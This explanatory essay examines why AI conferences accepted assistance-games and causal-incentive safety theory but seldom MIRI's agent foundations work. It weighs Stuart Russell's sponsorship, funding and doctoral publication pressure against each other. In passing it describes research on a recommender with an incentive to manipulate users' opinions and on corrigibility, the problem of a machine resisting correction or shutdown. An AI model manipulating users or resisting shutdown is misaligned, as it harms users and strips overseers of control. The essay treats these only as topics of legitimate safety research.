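# Academic sponsors, publication incentives and the acceptance of AI safety theory at research venues

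## Three bodies of safety theory and how conferences select papers

AI safety theory is the mathematical branch of AI safety. Its practitioners study how a machine could come to pursue something other than what people want, and what kind of design would rule that out, usually without building anything. Three bodies of this theory took shape in the 2010s. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed assistance games. A group around the London company DeepMind and the University of Oxford developed causal incentive analysis. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit also based in Berkeley, developed agent foundations. Leading AI conferences accepted papers on assistance games and causal incentives, but most agent foundations work never appeared at one.

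One explanation of the difference is institutional. A famous professor backed assistance games, doctoral students needed papers, DeepMind rewarded publication, and MIRI's staff had no academic careers to build. Whether this explanation is right depends partly on what the theories contain and how AI conferences choose papers.

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a game-theoretic model in which a person and a machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows at the start what the payoff depends on.

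For example, a household robot might be able to make either coffee or tea. Its owner wants one of the two, and the robot gives each a probability of one half. The right drink is worth 1 to both the robot and the owner, and the wrong one is worth 0. If the robot makes coffee without asking, the expected payoff is 0.5. If it asks first, it makes the right drink, but the delay lowers the payoff by 0.1, so both get 0.9. Asking is better whenever the delay lowers the payoff by less than 0.5. This behaviour follows from the shared payoff and the robot's uncertainty, so no programmer had to add a rule about asking. For the same reason, an owner who wants tea gains by leaving a teacup where the robot will see it.

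*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the game, which came to be usually called CIRL, after the paper's initials. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older technique in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward the person is pursuing, assuming the person acts optimally. The paper identifies two flaws in using this technique for safety. First, a robot that adopted a coffee drinker's reward as its own would get coffee for itself. Second, people who do a job efficiently are often poor teachers of it. The formal game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, probabilities for what happens next, a discount factor, and a parameter θ that fixes the reward and that only the human observes. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as the human acts.

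The paper's example shows why efficient behaviour is a poor way to teach a robot what a person values. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely, and the true value is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. A person acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that assumes efficient behaviour can conclude from two staples only that θ is below one half, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 but gain 4.1, provided the robot interprets the choice correctly and makes 50 of each.

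Planning for two cooperating players who each hold private information is in general extremely hard. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the joint problem reduces to planning for one agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a kind of problem studied for decades in computer science. They acknowledge that the reduced problem can still be very hard to solve.

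### Causal incentive analysis

Causal incentive analysis starts with a diagram. Suppose an algorithm chooses which posts to show a user, and its designers reward it for clicks. The diagram needs only three nodes, for the posts, the user's opinion, and the clicks. One arrow runs from posts to opinion, because reading posts changes people's opinions. Another runs from opinion to clicks, because people click on posts they agree with, and a third runs directly from posts to clicks.

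*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition for testing whether the algorithm in the diagram has an incentive to control the user's opinion. Let the reward U be the number of clicks, and let U(O_d) be the number of clicks that the posts actually shown would get if the user held the opinion that some other selection of posts, d, would have produced. The algorithm has an "instrumental control incentive" on opinion if the expected values of U(O_d) and U differ under every optimal policy. This means that the posts affect the reward by changing the user's opinion. The paper proves that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the reward. "Allows" means that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows produces the incentive, though others may not.

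In the example, the path runs from posts through opinion to clicks, so the designers have reason to worry that the algorithm will change the user's opinions to get more clicks. One remedy is to reward the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, but showing interesting posts still does.

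The same paper covers three more concepts. A variable has value of information if a decision-maker could do better by knowing it, and value of control if the decision-maker could do better by setting it. A response incentive exists when every optimal decision rule reacts to changes in a variable. This last concept connects the theory to fairness. If a university's grade predictor uses an applicant's high school, and race affects which school people attend, the best predictor responds to race even though nobody gave it that information. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams don't measure how strong an incentive is, and that someone has to know beforehand which arrows to draw.

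### Agent foundations

The term "agent foundations" comes from Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They took computer chess as their model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an ideal player would search the tree of possible moves. No machine could search the whole tree, but programmers could not have justified their shortcuts without the idea of a full search. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account for general intelligence, describing how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

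One of their problems is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They describe a box containing a machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. An observer may know every detail of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of ignorance, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that some distant digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since every statement implies a mathematical truth, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

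*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave MIRI's best-known answer. It treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of one half. A theorem prover slowly settles statements in the background. The prices satisfy the "logical induction criterion" if no trader whose strategy a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. If the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 50 cents for ever larger n, a trader could sell such shares, a few at a time, collecting 50 cents on each and paying out a dollar on about one in ten. To prevent those endless profits, the prices have to approach 10 cents before anyone computes the digits, provided that no fast method predicts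 them.

The main theorem is that some computable procedure meets the criterion. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), lists twelve properties that philosophers and logicians had wanted in such a reasoner. The procedure has all twelve, although its designers aimed for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation by fast traders. But it is very slow, and most of the guarantees hold only in the long run. The 2016 paper calls the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

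### CHAI, DeepMind and MIRI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at UC Berkeley that Stuart Russell has led since its founding in 2016. Russell is a professor of computer science and wrote, with Peter Norvig, the standard AI textbook, which is used at over 1,300 universities, according to CHAI's *Our People*. He co-wrote the CIRL paper with two other faculty members, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who both work on robot learning, and with its lead author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was then a doctoral student. CHAI (2022) counted 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers.

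DeepMind is an AI company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014. It is now called Google DeepMind and had about 6,000 employees in 2025. Tom Everitt led DeepMind's work on incentives. He shared the lead authorship of *Agent Incentives* with Ryan Carey, who was at Oxford, and Eric Langlois, who divided his time between DeepMind and Toronto. Legg was a co-author. In late 2020 Carey and Everitt founded a working group on causal incentives. FHI, Carey's institute at Oxford, listed the group's first four papers, three at AI conferences and one in the philosophy journal *Synthese*.

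MIRI is the oldest of the three. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to hasten smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to see the values of such a machine as an unsolved problem, and the institute changed course. By its own account, MIRI took its present name in 2013 and focused on foundational mathematics from then until 2018. Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Scott Garrabrant, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch wrote much of that work. The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024, after Soares and Yudkowsky lost confidence that such research would produce significant results in time (MIRI, 2024). The institute now campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

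### From submission to decision

In most sciences, careers depend on journal articles, and conferences are for discussing work in progress. In computer science, and particularly in AI, the main conferences review complete papers and archive them permanently. They also reach a decision within a few months, while a journal may take a year or more, and this speed is important in a fast-moving field. Hiring committees and doctoral supervisors came to treat a paper at one of the big annual conferences as the main sign of success. The two conferences that matter most here are NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (abbreviated NIPS until 2018), and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In the years in question, each accepted between a fifth and a quarter of its submissions.

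Authors submit by a fixed deadline and within a strict page limit, typically seven or eight pages plus references. The organisers match each paper to several reviewers, mostly researchers and advanced students who have their own papers in the same round. The reviewers write reports and score the paper on criteria such as soundness, novelty, clarity and likely importance. Authors then have about a week to send a short response. They can correct a misreading but cannot rewrite the paper, whereas a journal editor may ask for several rounds of revisions. After the response, the reviewers discuss the paper. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reports and recommends a decision, and the programme chairs settle the final list. Authors whose papers are rejected usually revise them and submit to the next conference.

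The page limit constrains some kinds of theory more than others. Both the CIRL paper and *Agent Incentives* moved proofs into a supplement, which reviewers are not required to read. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a sympathetic outsider, described *Logical Induction* in his blog post *Stuff That’s Happened* as a "major 130-page paper". The shorter conference version leaves out the proofs altogether.

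In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors do not know who reviewed it. Double-blind review hides both groups' names. NIPS and AAAI both used double-blind review for the papers discussed here, so a famous name could not openly count in a paper's favour. The protection is imperfect because a reviewer may already have seen the work elsewhere with the names attached.

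"Published at NeurIPS" can also refer to either the main track or a workshop. The main track is the competitive part, and its papers go into the proceedings. Workshops are smaller meetings on special topics, attached to the conference and run by their own organisers, who accept papers much more freely. Many keep no formal proceedings, so authors can submit the same material to a main track later. A preprint is a paper that its authors post online, usually on the server arXiv, without waiting for review. A technical report is much the same, but carries an institution's label. A single line of work may appear in several of these forms. *Agent Incentives* merged two preprints, from 2019 and 2020, and its authors had taken the second to a safety workshop at AAAI before AAAI's main track accepted the combined paper for 2021.

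### The record and its possible explanations

The CIRL paper appeared in the main track of NIPS in 2016, as few other papers on long-term safety did. Of the six that Krakovna (2016) picked out in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, two were in the main conference and four in workshops, including a poster on off switches that Hadfield-Menell and Russell co-wrote. *Agent Incentives* appeared in the main track of AAAI in 2021. Agent foundations papers seldom appeared in main conference tracks. Of the twelve papers that MIRI lists for 2016, five (including *Logical Induction*) remained preprints or technical reports, three went to an AAAI workshop, two were published in journals years later, and two appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a respected venue. There were other exceptions in later years, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), MIRI's fullest later statement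 of the programme, is listed only as a preprint. Researchers also posted a good deal of their work on web forums such as LessWrong instead of writing it up as papers.

Where researchers work is one possible explanation. A young researcher at Berkeley or DeepMind has colleagues who have written dozens of accepted papers and know what reviewers expect, and may need to publish to earn a degree or a promotion. MIRI researchers had few such colleagues and little career incentive to publish.

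The content of the work is another factor in whether conferences accept it. The CIRL paper states a new problem in terms that many NIPS reviewers used every day, and it includes an algorithm and an experiment. *Agent Incentives* settles questions about influence diagrams that decision analysts had been working on since the 1960s, and it is also relevant to fairness, a popular subject at AI conferences by 2021. Logical uncertainty also has a respectable academic history, going back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, but much of it is in philosophy and mathematical logic, so a machine learning reviewer could find nothing wrong with the theorems and still not see what they were for.

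Or the authors may have chosen not to write conference papers, which take weeks of work that adds nothing to the mathematics. They may think that time is short, or that the readers they need are already on a forum.

These explanations are hard to separate because one decision can fit all of them. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately limited their agenda to "uncrowded" problems. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial for reliable software, mainly because an active community was already studying it. The choice was theirs, but it also determined the content of the work and more or less guaranteed a shortage of reviewers who knew the problems. It was an easier choice at a nonprofit than it would have been for a doctoral student, who needs enough people in the field to examine the thesis and offer a job afterwards. MIRI was presumably also more attractive to people who cared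 little for academic careers. If so, some of what looks like MIRI's effect on its researchers was already true of them before they arrived.

The published record cannot settle the matter because it doesn't include rejections. A technical report looks the same on a publication list whether three conferences rejected it or nobody submitted it. The sample is also small, and in 2016 the topics and institutions overlapped almost completely, with assistance games coming from Berkeley's computer science department and logical induction from MIRI. A paper on a MIRI problem by university researchers, or one that a MIRI author submitted from a university, would help separate the effect of the institution from that of the topic.

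## The case that Stuart Russell's sponsorship opened the venues

One institutional explanation is that conferences accepted work on assistance games largely because Stuart Russell backed it. He co-wrote the papers, supervised the students, raised the money and vouched for the subject in public. Nobody of comparable standing in AI did as much for logical induction. On this view, agent foundations might have fared as well with a sponsor of the same rank.

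### Russell's standing and his turn to AI risk

Russell already had high standing in computer science. Russell's *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (2020) cites a survey in *Nature* that ranked his textbook as the most widely adopted of roughly 80,000 in the field. He had also helped to create inverse reinforcement learning, the technique that the CIRL paper builds on. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng published some of the first algorithms for it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which ranks with NeurIPS. When he argued that the technique needed changing for safety, he was revising his own work, so colleagues could hardly take him for an outsider who had misunderstood it.

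Russell's public involvement with long-term risk began more than two years before the paper. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), a charity evaluator's interview notes, lists him as a board member of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). That May, he joined the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek in calling for more research on the dangers of AI (Moss, 2014). In December he urged AI researchers to rethink the goals of their work. He conceded that nobody had proved AI would end the world, but said there was "no need for a proof, just a convincing argument" (CSER, *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, 2014).

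Funding followed in January 2015, when Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, $10 million to distribute for research on keeping AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the first round as the first set of grants explicitly seeking to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 projects, including Russell's, won grants. In the spring of 2016, he and Anca Dragan taught a graduate course at Berkeley on human-compatible AI.

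### The founding and funding of CHAI

The centre came next, with a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (29 August 2016). The grant came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and later shortened its name to Open Philanthropy. Russell's co-investigators and collaborators were Abbeel, Dragan and five professors of computer science or psychology at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Several had long records in the field. According to CHAI, Bart Selman of Cornell has won six best-paper awards, and Michael Wellman of Michigan is a former executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

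Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for the grant. A centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers on it. It would let people already working on the subject spend more time on it. And a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. Open Philanthropy also had the impression, from an unfinished study of how new fields grow, that philanthropists who succeed in building a field very often fund new academic centres.

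Open Philanthropy thought highly of Russell, writing that he seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI "than any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware". This compares his priorities, not his scientific ability, with those of his peers. Open Philanthropy separately called him an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. Berkeley staff reviewed the text before publication, so harsh criticism was unlikely, but the funder was committing several million dollars on the basis of its judgement.

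The grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of that was committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new money.

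The funder also recorded a forecast so that it could later check its judgement. It gave a 50 per cent chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would consider CHAI's reputation in the field reasonably good. The notices of the later grants do not include the outcome. The probability was modest for a centre with such an eminent director, but both conditions had to hold, and the spending target depended on other donors.

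In November 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended another $200,000 over two years for CHAI's graduate students and postdocs, according to *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019), published by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The main renewal came in 2021 and was for $11,955,246 over five years, a figure amended in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). That is about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the original rate, which suggests the funder was satisfied by then. CHAI also received money through a nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 for that collaboration, partly to pay machine learning researchers, and Good Ventures lists a later $500,000 for interns.

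Russell was still CHAI's director in 2026, according to Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*, and Mark Nitzberg was its executive director. CHAI then listed ten faculty members and seven research fellows, most of them postdocs. Its annual workshop drew 30 people in 2017. CHAI invited about 250 to the tenth, in June 2026, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) counted 32 papers by student researchers and four completed doctorates in the twelve months to April 2023. Many of those papers have little to do with assistance games; one, for instance, showed how to beat superhuman Go programs.

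### Five ways a sponsor could raise acceptance

"Sponsorship" covers several different mechanisms, and they leave different traces.

The crudest way sponsorship could have helped is that a famous name on the paper swayed reviewers. If so, the advantage should disappear when reviewers can neither see nor guess who wrote the paper. The name should also raise their opinion of everything in the paper, including the soundness of the proofs, since a reviewer in awe of an author tends to trust the details. An unknown author submitting the identical text should do worse.

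Experienced co-authors also improve the paper itself. They know how much background a reviewer needs, which experiment will answer the obvious objection, and what to cut to fit eight pages. These improvements are in the text, so they still help under double-blind review. They should help with almost any subject, and any experienced author should be able to make them, even one unknown to the public.

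A sponsor also attracts good students. Recruitment takes years to affect publications, and it mostly increases the number of good papers a group writes, without changing an existing paper's chances of acceptance. Strong recruits should also publish well on topics other than safety.

Of the five, only respectability would help people who had never met Russell. If he persuaded AI researchers that the control of advanced machines was a serious subject, anyone's papers on it should have become easier to publish. The effect should be strongest on reviewers' judgements of importance, because endorsing a problem doesn't improve the technical quality of papers about it. In 2016 NIPS reviewers scored potential impact separately from technical quality, and the conference published the reviews of accepted papers, including CIRL.

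Finally, a well-connected professor can organise workshops and knows many reviewers. If these connections are the main reason papers get accepted, a group should do best at events run by its friends and worse in main tracks, where it has less say over who reviews its work. CHAI had such access to workshops. Hadfield-Menell organised one on reliable machine learning at NIPS in 2016 and another on aligned AI in 2018. Main-track reviewing was harder to influence. *The review process for NIPS 2016* (von Luxburg, Guyon and colleagues, 2016) reports that the area chair picked one reviewer for each paper by hand, and a matching system assigned two more invited reviewers and three volunteers. Papers received six reviews on average, and area chairs made their decisions in pairs. A friendly reviewer could help, but would usually have had to persuade several others.

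All five depend on someone submitting the paper, and the sponsor's influence is best documented at that step. Russell writes that CHAI aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences because it wanted its approach to become normal there rather than stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". A director who sets such a policy will get more papers accepted even if reviewers treat them like any others.

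### What the dates allow

CHAI's launch cannot explain why NIPS accepted the CIRL paper. NIPS's *Call for Papers* (2016) set the submission deadline at 20 May, and the preprint appeared in June. The official calendar (NIPS, 2016) allowed authors to respond to reviews from 17 to 22 July. It gives no date for decisions, but they must have come between then and 27 October, when final versions were due. Even if the decision came after CHAI was announced on 29 August, the paper had been finished three months before the announcement and most of the reviews were in. Two days after the announcement, Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, used the CIRL paper as an example of the research the centre would do, so if either helped the other, the paper helped the centre.

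Russell was involved early enough to have had an effect. He was a co-author and one of Hadfield-Menell's three advisers, he had his FLI grant, and he had been arguing in public for two years that the problem was real. His skill as a co-author and some gain in respectability could therefore have helped. The dates make it unlikely that recruitment mattered much, since Hadfield-Menell was already a doctoral student at Berkeley.

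Anonymous review did not fully rule out the influence of Russell's name. NIPS hid authors' identities but let them post preprints, and the CIRL preprint was online with all four names during the review period. The organisers asked reviewers not to look for such papers, but a reviewer who came across one anyway could continue. Someone who knew Russell's recent talks might also have guessed that he was involved. Nobody can now establish what the six anonymous reviewers knew in the summer of 2016, so the effect of a famous name under these conditions has to be estimated from experiments on peer review.

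One acceptance is also weak evidence for any special cause, because NIPS accepted 568 of 2,406 submissions that year, almost one in four. A competent paper by experienced authors had a fair chance without a sponsor.

### Whether Abbeel and Dragan could have done it without Russell

Two of Russell's co-authors on CIRL, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, were accomplished conference authors themselves. Abbeel had seven papers at NIPS in 2016, the second-highest total listed in Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2016 Venue Overview*. He had worked on learning from human demonstrations for over a decade, and Dragan specialised in how robots and people interact. They are unlikely to have needed Russell's help to write for NIPS.

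The early papers are not enough to separate the contributions of Russell, Abbeel and Dragan. All three professors co-authored CIRL and its two best-known successors, *The Off-Switch Game* and *Inverse Reward Design*, three papers that Hadfield-Menell discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021). Russell and Dragan also co-authored a fourth paper, on whether robots should be obedient. All four appeared at major conferences in 2016 and 2017.

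After that the author lists diverge. The outputs that Russell selected for the 2020 report include at least seven conference papers from 2018 to 2020, on learning or modelling what people want, that don't have his name on them. Three were at NeurIPS or ICML, one was at the International Conference on Learning Representations, another leading venue, and the rest were at respected conferences on uncertainty or on human-robot interaction. Dragan co-authored all seven and Abbeel three. Russell also had papers at leading conferences in 2018 and 2020 with neither of them. If Russell's fame were essential, Dragan's papers without him should have been harder to publish. Instead the professors look more or less interchangeable, which fits the view that what counts is knowing how to write for the venue.

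This evidence has two weaknesses. The report lists successes, so it would leave out any rejections of papers without Russell's name. The later papers also came after CIRL, when Russell might already have made the subject respectable enough for others to publish on it without him.

Without Russell, Abbeel and Dragan could probably still have got CIRL accepted, but it is much less clear that they would have turned from robots to the control of superhuman machines in the first place. Open Philanthropy knew of no equally senior academic who cared as much about the risks from such machines, though its staff had been looking for people to fund. Russell's largest contribution may have been to pick the question and pose it as a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which his co-authors already knew how to solve and present. That is an effect of sponsorship, but it works through the paper's content,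 which a reviewer would have responded to without knowing that Russell was involved.

### Students and respectability after 2016

There is clearer evidence of recruitment in the years since. Rohin Shah was a student of programming languages when he switched to AI safety and joined CHAI in 2017. He was the lead author of two of the seven papers without Russell. Jaime Fisac's interest began with the 2016 course, and by 2020, by CHAI's count, 12 of his 21 papers since July 2016 were directly relevant to CHAI's goals. The committee that admits doctoral students to Berkeley's AI laboratory noticed more applicants naming CHAI in their statements, and a record six new students joined in the autumn of 2020. Several CHAI professors sit on that committee, so it was not neutral. But the number of students is easy to check, and having more students leads to more papers.

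The case that Russell's sponsorship made AI safety respectable relies more on CHAI's own opinion. Russell lists "legitimacy building" among CHAI's goals and says that when researchers are open about their concern with catastrophic risk, others find it easier to engage with the subject, publish on it and apply for money. The report credits CHAI's papers with helping to make AI safety respectable within mainstream AI. Supporting evidence includes hundreds of invited talks, some of them keynotes at major AI conferences, and the fourth edition of the textbook, which covers the risks. A little over half of those who attended the 2020 workshop said it led them to change their work significantly, although CHAI chose the participants on the recommendation of earlier ones.

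The most telling case is MIT's hiring of Hadfield-Menell as an assistant professor. As far as CHAI knew, he was the first person a major university had hired after a job talk about misalignment risks and assistance games. Unlike a blind reviewer, a hiring committee sees the candidate's name, hears what the work is for and reads letters from senior people, so Russell's support probably counted for more there than at NIPS.

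### MIRI's own link with Russell

If Russell's endorsement alone opened venues, MIRI should have benefited too. MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that he had become a research adviser. Early the next year MIRI (2016) reported a $75,000 grant to work with him and a postdoc on corrigibility, the problem of building a machine that does not resist correction or shutdown. MIRI had already received other marks of acceptance. The open letter that leading AI scientists signed in January 2015 cites several MIRI papers (Muehlhauser, 2015, *February 2015 Newsletter*). The FLI competition that funded Russell also funded a project by Benya Fallenstein at MIRI. Open Philanthropy observed the competition's panel and thought it had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety community.

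Most of MIRI's papers from 2016 stayed outside the main conferences, so having an adviser as eminent as Russell was not enough. This counts against the idea that his approval made the whole subject publishable, though it may have helped make the part he worked on publishable. It provides little evidence about the effect of co-authorship, since Russell did not co-author MIRI's main papers. It also doesn't show how many of the 2016 papers MIRI submitted.

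Co-authorship with Russell probably would not have gotten *Logical Induction* into NIPS, given the conference's rules. The NIPS call listed reinforcement learning, Markov decision processes and multi-agent coordination among its subjects, all of which describe CIRL. It did not list mathematical logic, and although the list was not exhaustive, area chairs could reject a paper as out of scope without further review. NIPS also asked that any new algorithm come with at least an illustration of how it could eventually lead to a machine learning application, and Garrabrant and colleagues called their own algorithm impractical. Russell could have advised them to send the paper to a different conference or to recast part of it as a learning problem, and that advice might have helped more than his co-authorship.

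### Hutter and Wooldridge

Marcus Hutter is a useful comparison because the theory he sponsored was about as abstract as MIRI's. In 2000 he introduced AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, and no computer can run it. Hutter's doctoral students included Shane Legg, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt. In 2015 Leike and Hutter published a paper at the Conference on Learning Theory showing that AIXI can behave very badly under unlucky initial assumptions. In 2017 Everitt, Hutter and others published a paper at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence about agents whose reward signal is corrupt. Leike was also the lead author of one of MIRI's two papers at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

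Hutter was well known among theorists but far less famous than Russell in the wider field. His students still published work on idealised agents at serious conferences, some of it far from any application. This fits the view that a supervisor's experience matters and fame doesn't. It also suggests that conferences with the right readers would accept abstract work. Here too, authors and readers shared the language of reinforcement learning, and an article about AIXI can draw on decades of work on learning agents in a way that an article about logical uncertainty cannot.

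Causal incentive analysis reached research venues with even less help from a famous professor. *Agent Incentives* had no such professor among its authors, and its most senior author, Legg, worked at DeepMind. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor who wrote a standard textbook on multi-agent systems, became a co-author when the theory expanded from one decision-maker to several. He, his student Lewis Hammond, Everitt and others published work on these causal games at the main conference on multi-agent systems in 2021 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. By then AAAI had accepted the single-agent theory. Wooldridge could bring knowledge of game theory and its research community, but he joined too late to have helped the theory gain its first acceptance.

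Leike, Everitt and Hammond, like Hadfield-Menell, each had a senior sponsor, and all four were also doctoral students with theses to finish.

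## The case that doctoral students' need for papers mattered most

Another institutional explanation is that doctoral students' need for papers did more than Russell's backing to get assistance games and causal incentive analysis published. A student's degree and later job depend on accepted papers, so students choose problems that can become papers, finish writing them up, and resubmit them after a rejection. Much of the safety theory that conferences accepted has a student as first author, and in machine learning the first author is usually the person who did most of the work. MIRI's researchers weren't working toward degrees, so they could stop once they had a proof.

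### What departments and employers expect

Some computer science departments require doctoral students to publish. Under Florida State University's *Exception to the PhD Student Publication Requirement*, a paper normally counts only if it appears at a venue ranked B or higher by the Computing Research and Education Association, which grades conferences and journals. A proof posted on a web forum would therefore not normally count. Papers can also help students earlier in the degree. Under the University of Alabama's *Computer Science Qualifying Exam* (2025), students can use a paper from a reputable peer-reviewed conference or journal to show they are ready for doctoral research.

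The Middle East Technical University (METU) in Ankara adopted a publication rule in February 2026. According to METU's *Publication Requirements*, the students it covers must have a minimum publication record before they can defend a thesis. Students who reach that stage without one may suspend their registration one semester at a time, for up to four semesters.

Not every university has such a rule. For computer science students who started by autumn 2025, the summary in New York University's *Ph.D. Degree Requirements* lists breadth, depth and teaching requirements, a proposal and a thesis, but no publications. Even without a rule, examiners tend to be more comfortable with a thesis whose chapters have passed review at a good conference, because other specialists have already checked the work. The students who matter most here didn't train at any of these four universities, and rules from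 2025 and 2026 don't show what Berkeley expected in 2016.

The evidence on jobs is less direct. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) reports that AI faculty publish more than 4.5 papers per person a year, double the rate of a decade earlier and over twice the rate in other areas of computer science. Applicants for faculty posts want to join people who publish at that rate, although a professor's total usually includes papers that students led. According to *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025), researchers often need frequent papers at top conferences to keep their funding, and some submit unfinished work just to get reviews. Both are position papers calling for reform, so their authors had a reason to emphasize the pressure to publish.

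The same pressure could have kept students away from AI safety. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* warns that excessive competition discourages creativity and risk-taking. In 2015 a game in which a robot is unsure what humans want was surely a riskier topic than a better algorithm for a familiar benchmark. A student who wanted only papers would have picked a popular subject. The need for papers can explain only why a student who already cared about safety wrote it up for NIPS.

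### When a submission is worth the work

The same paper can be worth submitting for one author and not for another. Suppose, for illustration, that preparing a paper and submitting it up to three times takes three months of work, and that each submission has an independent 0.25 probability of acceptance. All three then fail with probability 0.75³, or about 0.42, so the chance of acceptance is about 0.58.

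A doctoral student who values an acceptance at six months of work expects a return of about 3.5 months, which is more than the three-month cost, so the student submits. A researcher at a nonprofit who values an acceptance at one month expects only 0.58 months and does not submit. The break-even value is 3 ÷ 0.58, or about 5.2 months. Six months is a reasonable figure for a student under a rule like METU's, where a missing paper can delay the degree by a semester or more.

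The student's margin is small, however, and depends on assuming that each decision is independent of the last. A rejection is some evidence that the paper is weak. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) measured how strong that evidence is in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. As programme chairs of NeurIPS 2021, they sent a random tenth of the submissions to two committees, neither of which knew about the other. Among the 882 papers still under review when the first reports came out, the committees disagreed on 23 per cent, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. In a smaller experiment of the same kind at the 2014 conference, the figure was 17.5 per cent.

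If the second and third submissions in the example each succeed with probability 0.149, the overall chance of acceptance falls to about 0.46. The student then expects to gain 2.7 months from three months of work and should not submit. But authors act on the chances they think they have, which Beygelzimer and colleagues found were far too high. In 2021 the median author predicted a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, while the actual rate was about 26 per cent.

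| Chance of success at each submission | Chance of acceptance within three | Student's expected return | Nonprofit researcher's expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each time | 0.58 | 3.5 months | 0.58 months |
| 0.25, then 0.149 twice | 0.46 | 2.7 months | 0.46 months |
| 0.70 each time (as authors believe) | 0.97 | 5.8 months | 0.97 months |

If submitting takes three months, the nonprofit researcher should not submit under any of these assumptions, but whether the student should submit depends on which assumption is used. The example therefore better explains why someone without a career incentive would not submit than why a student would.

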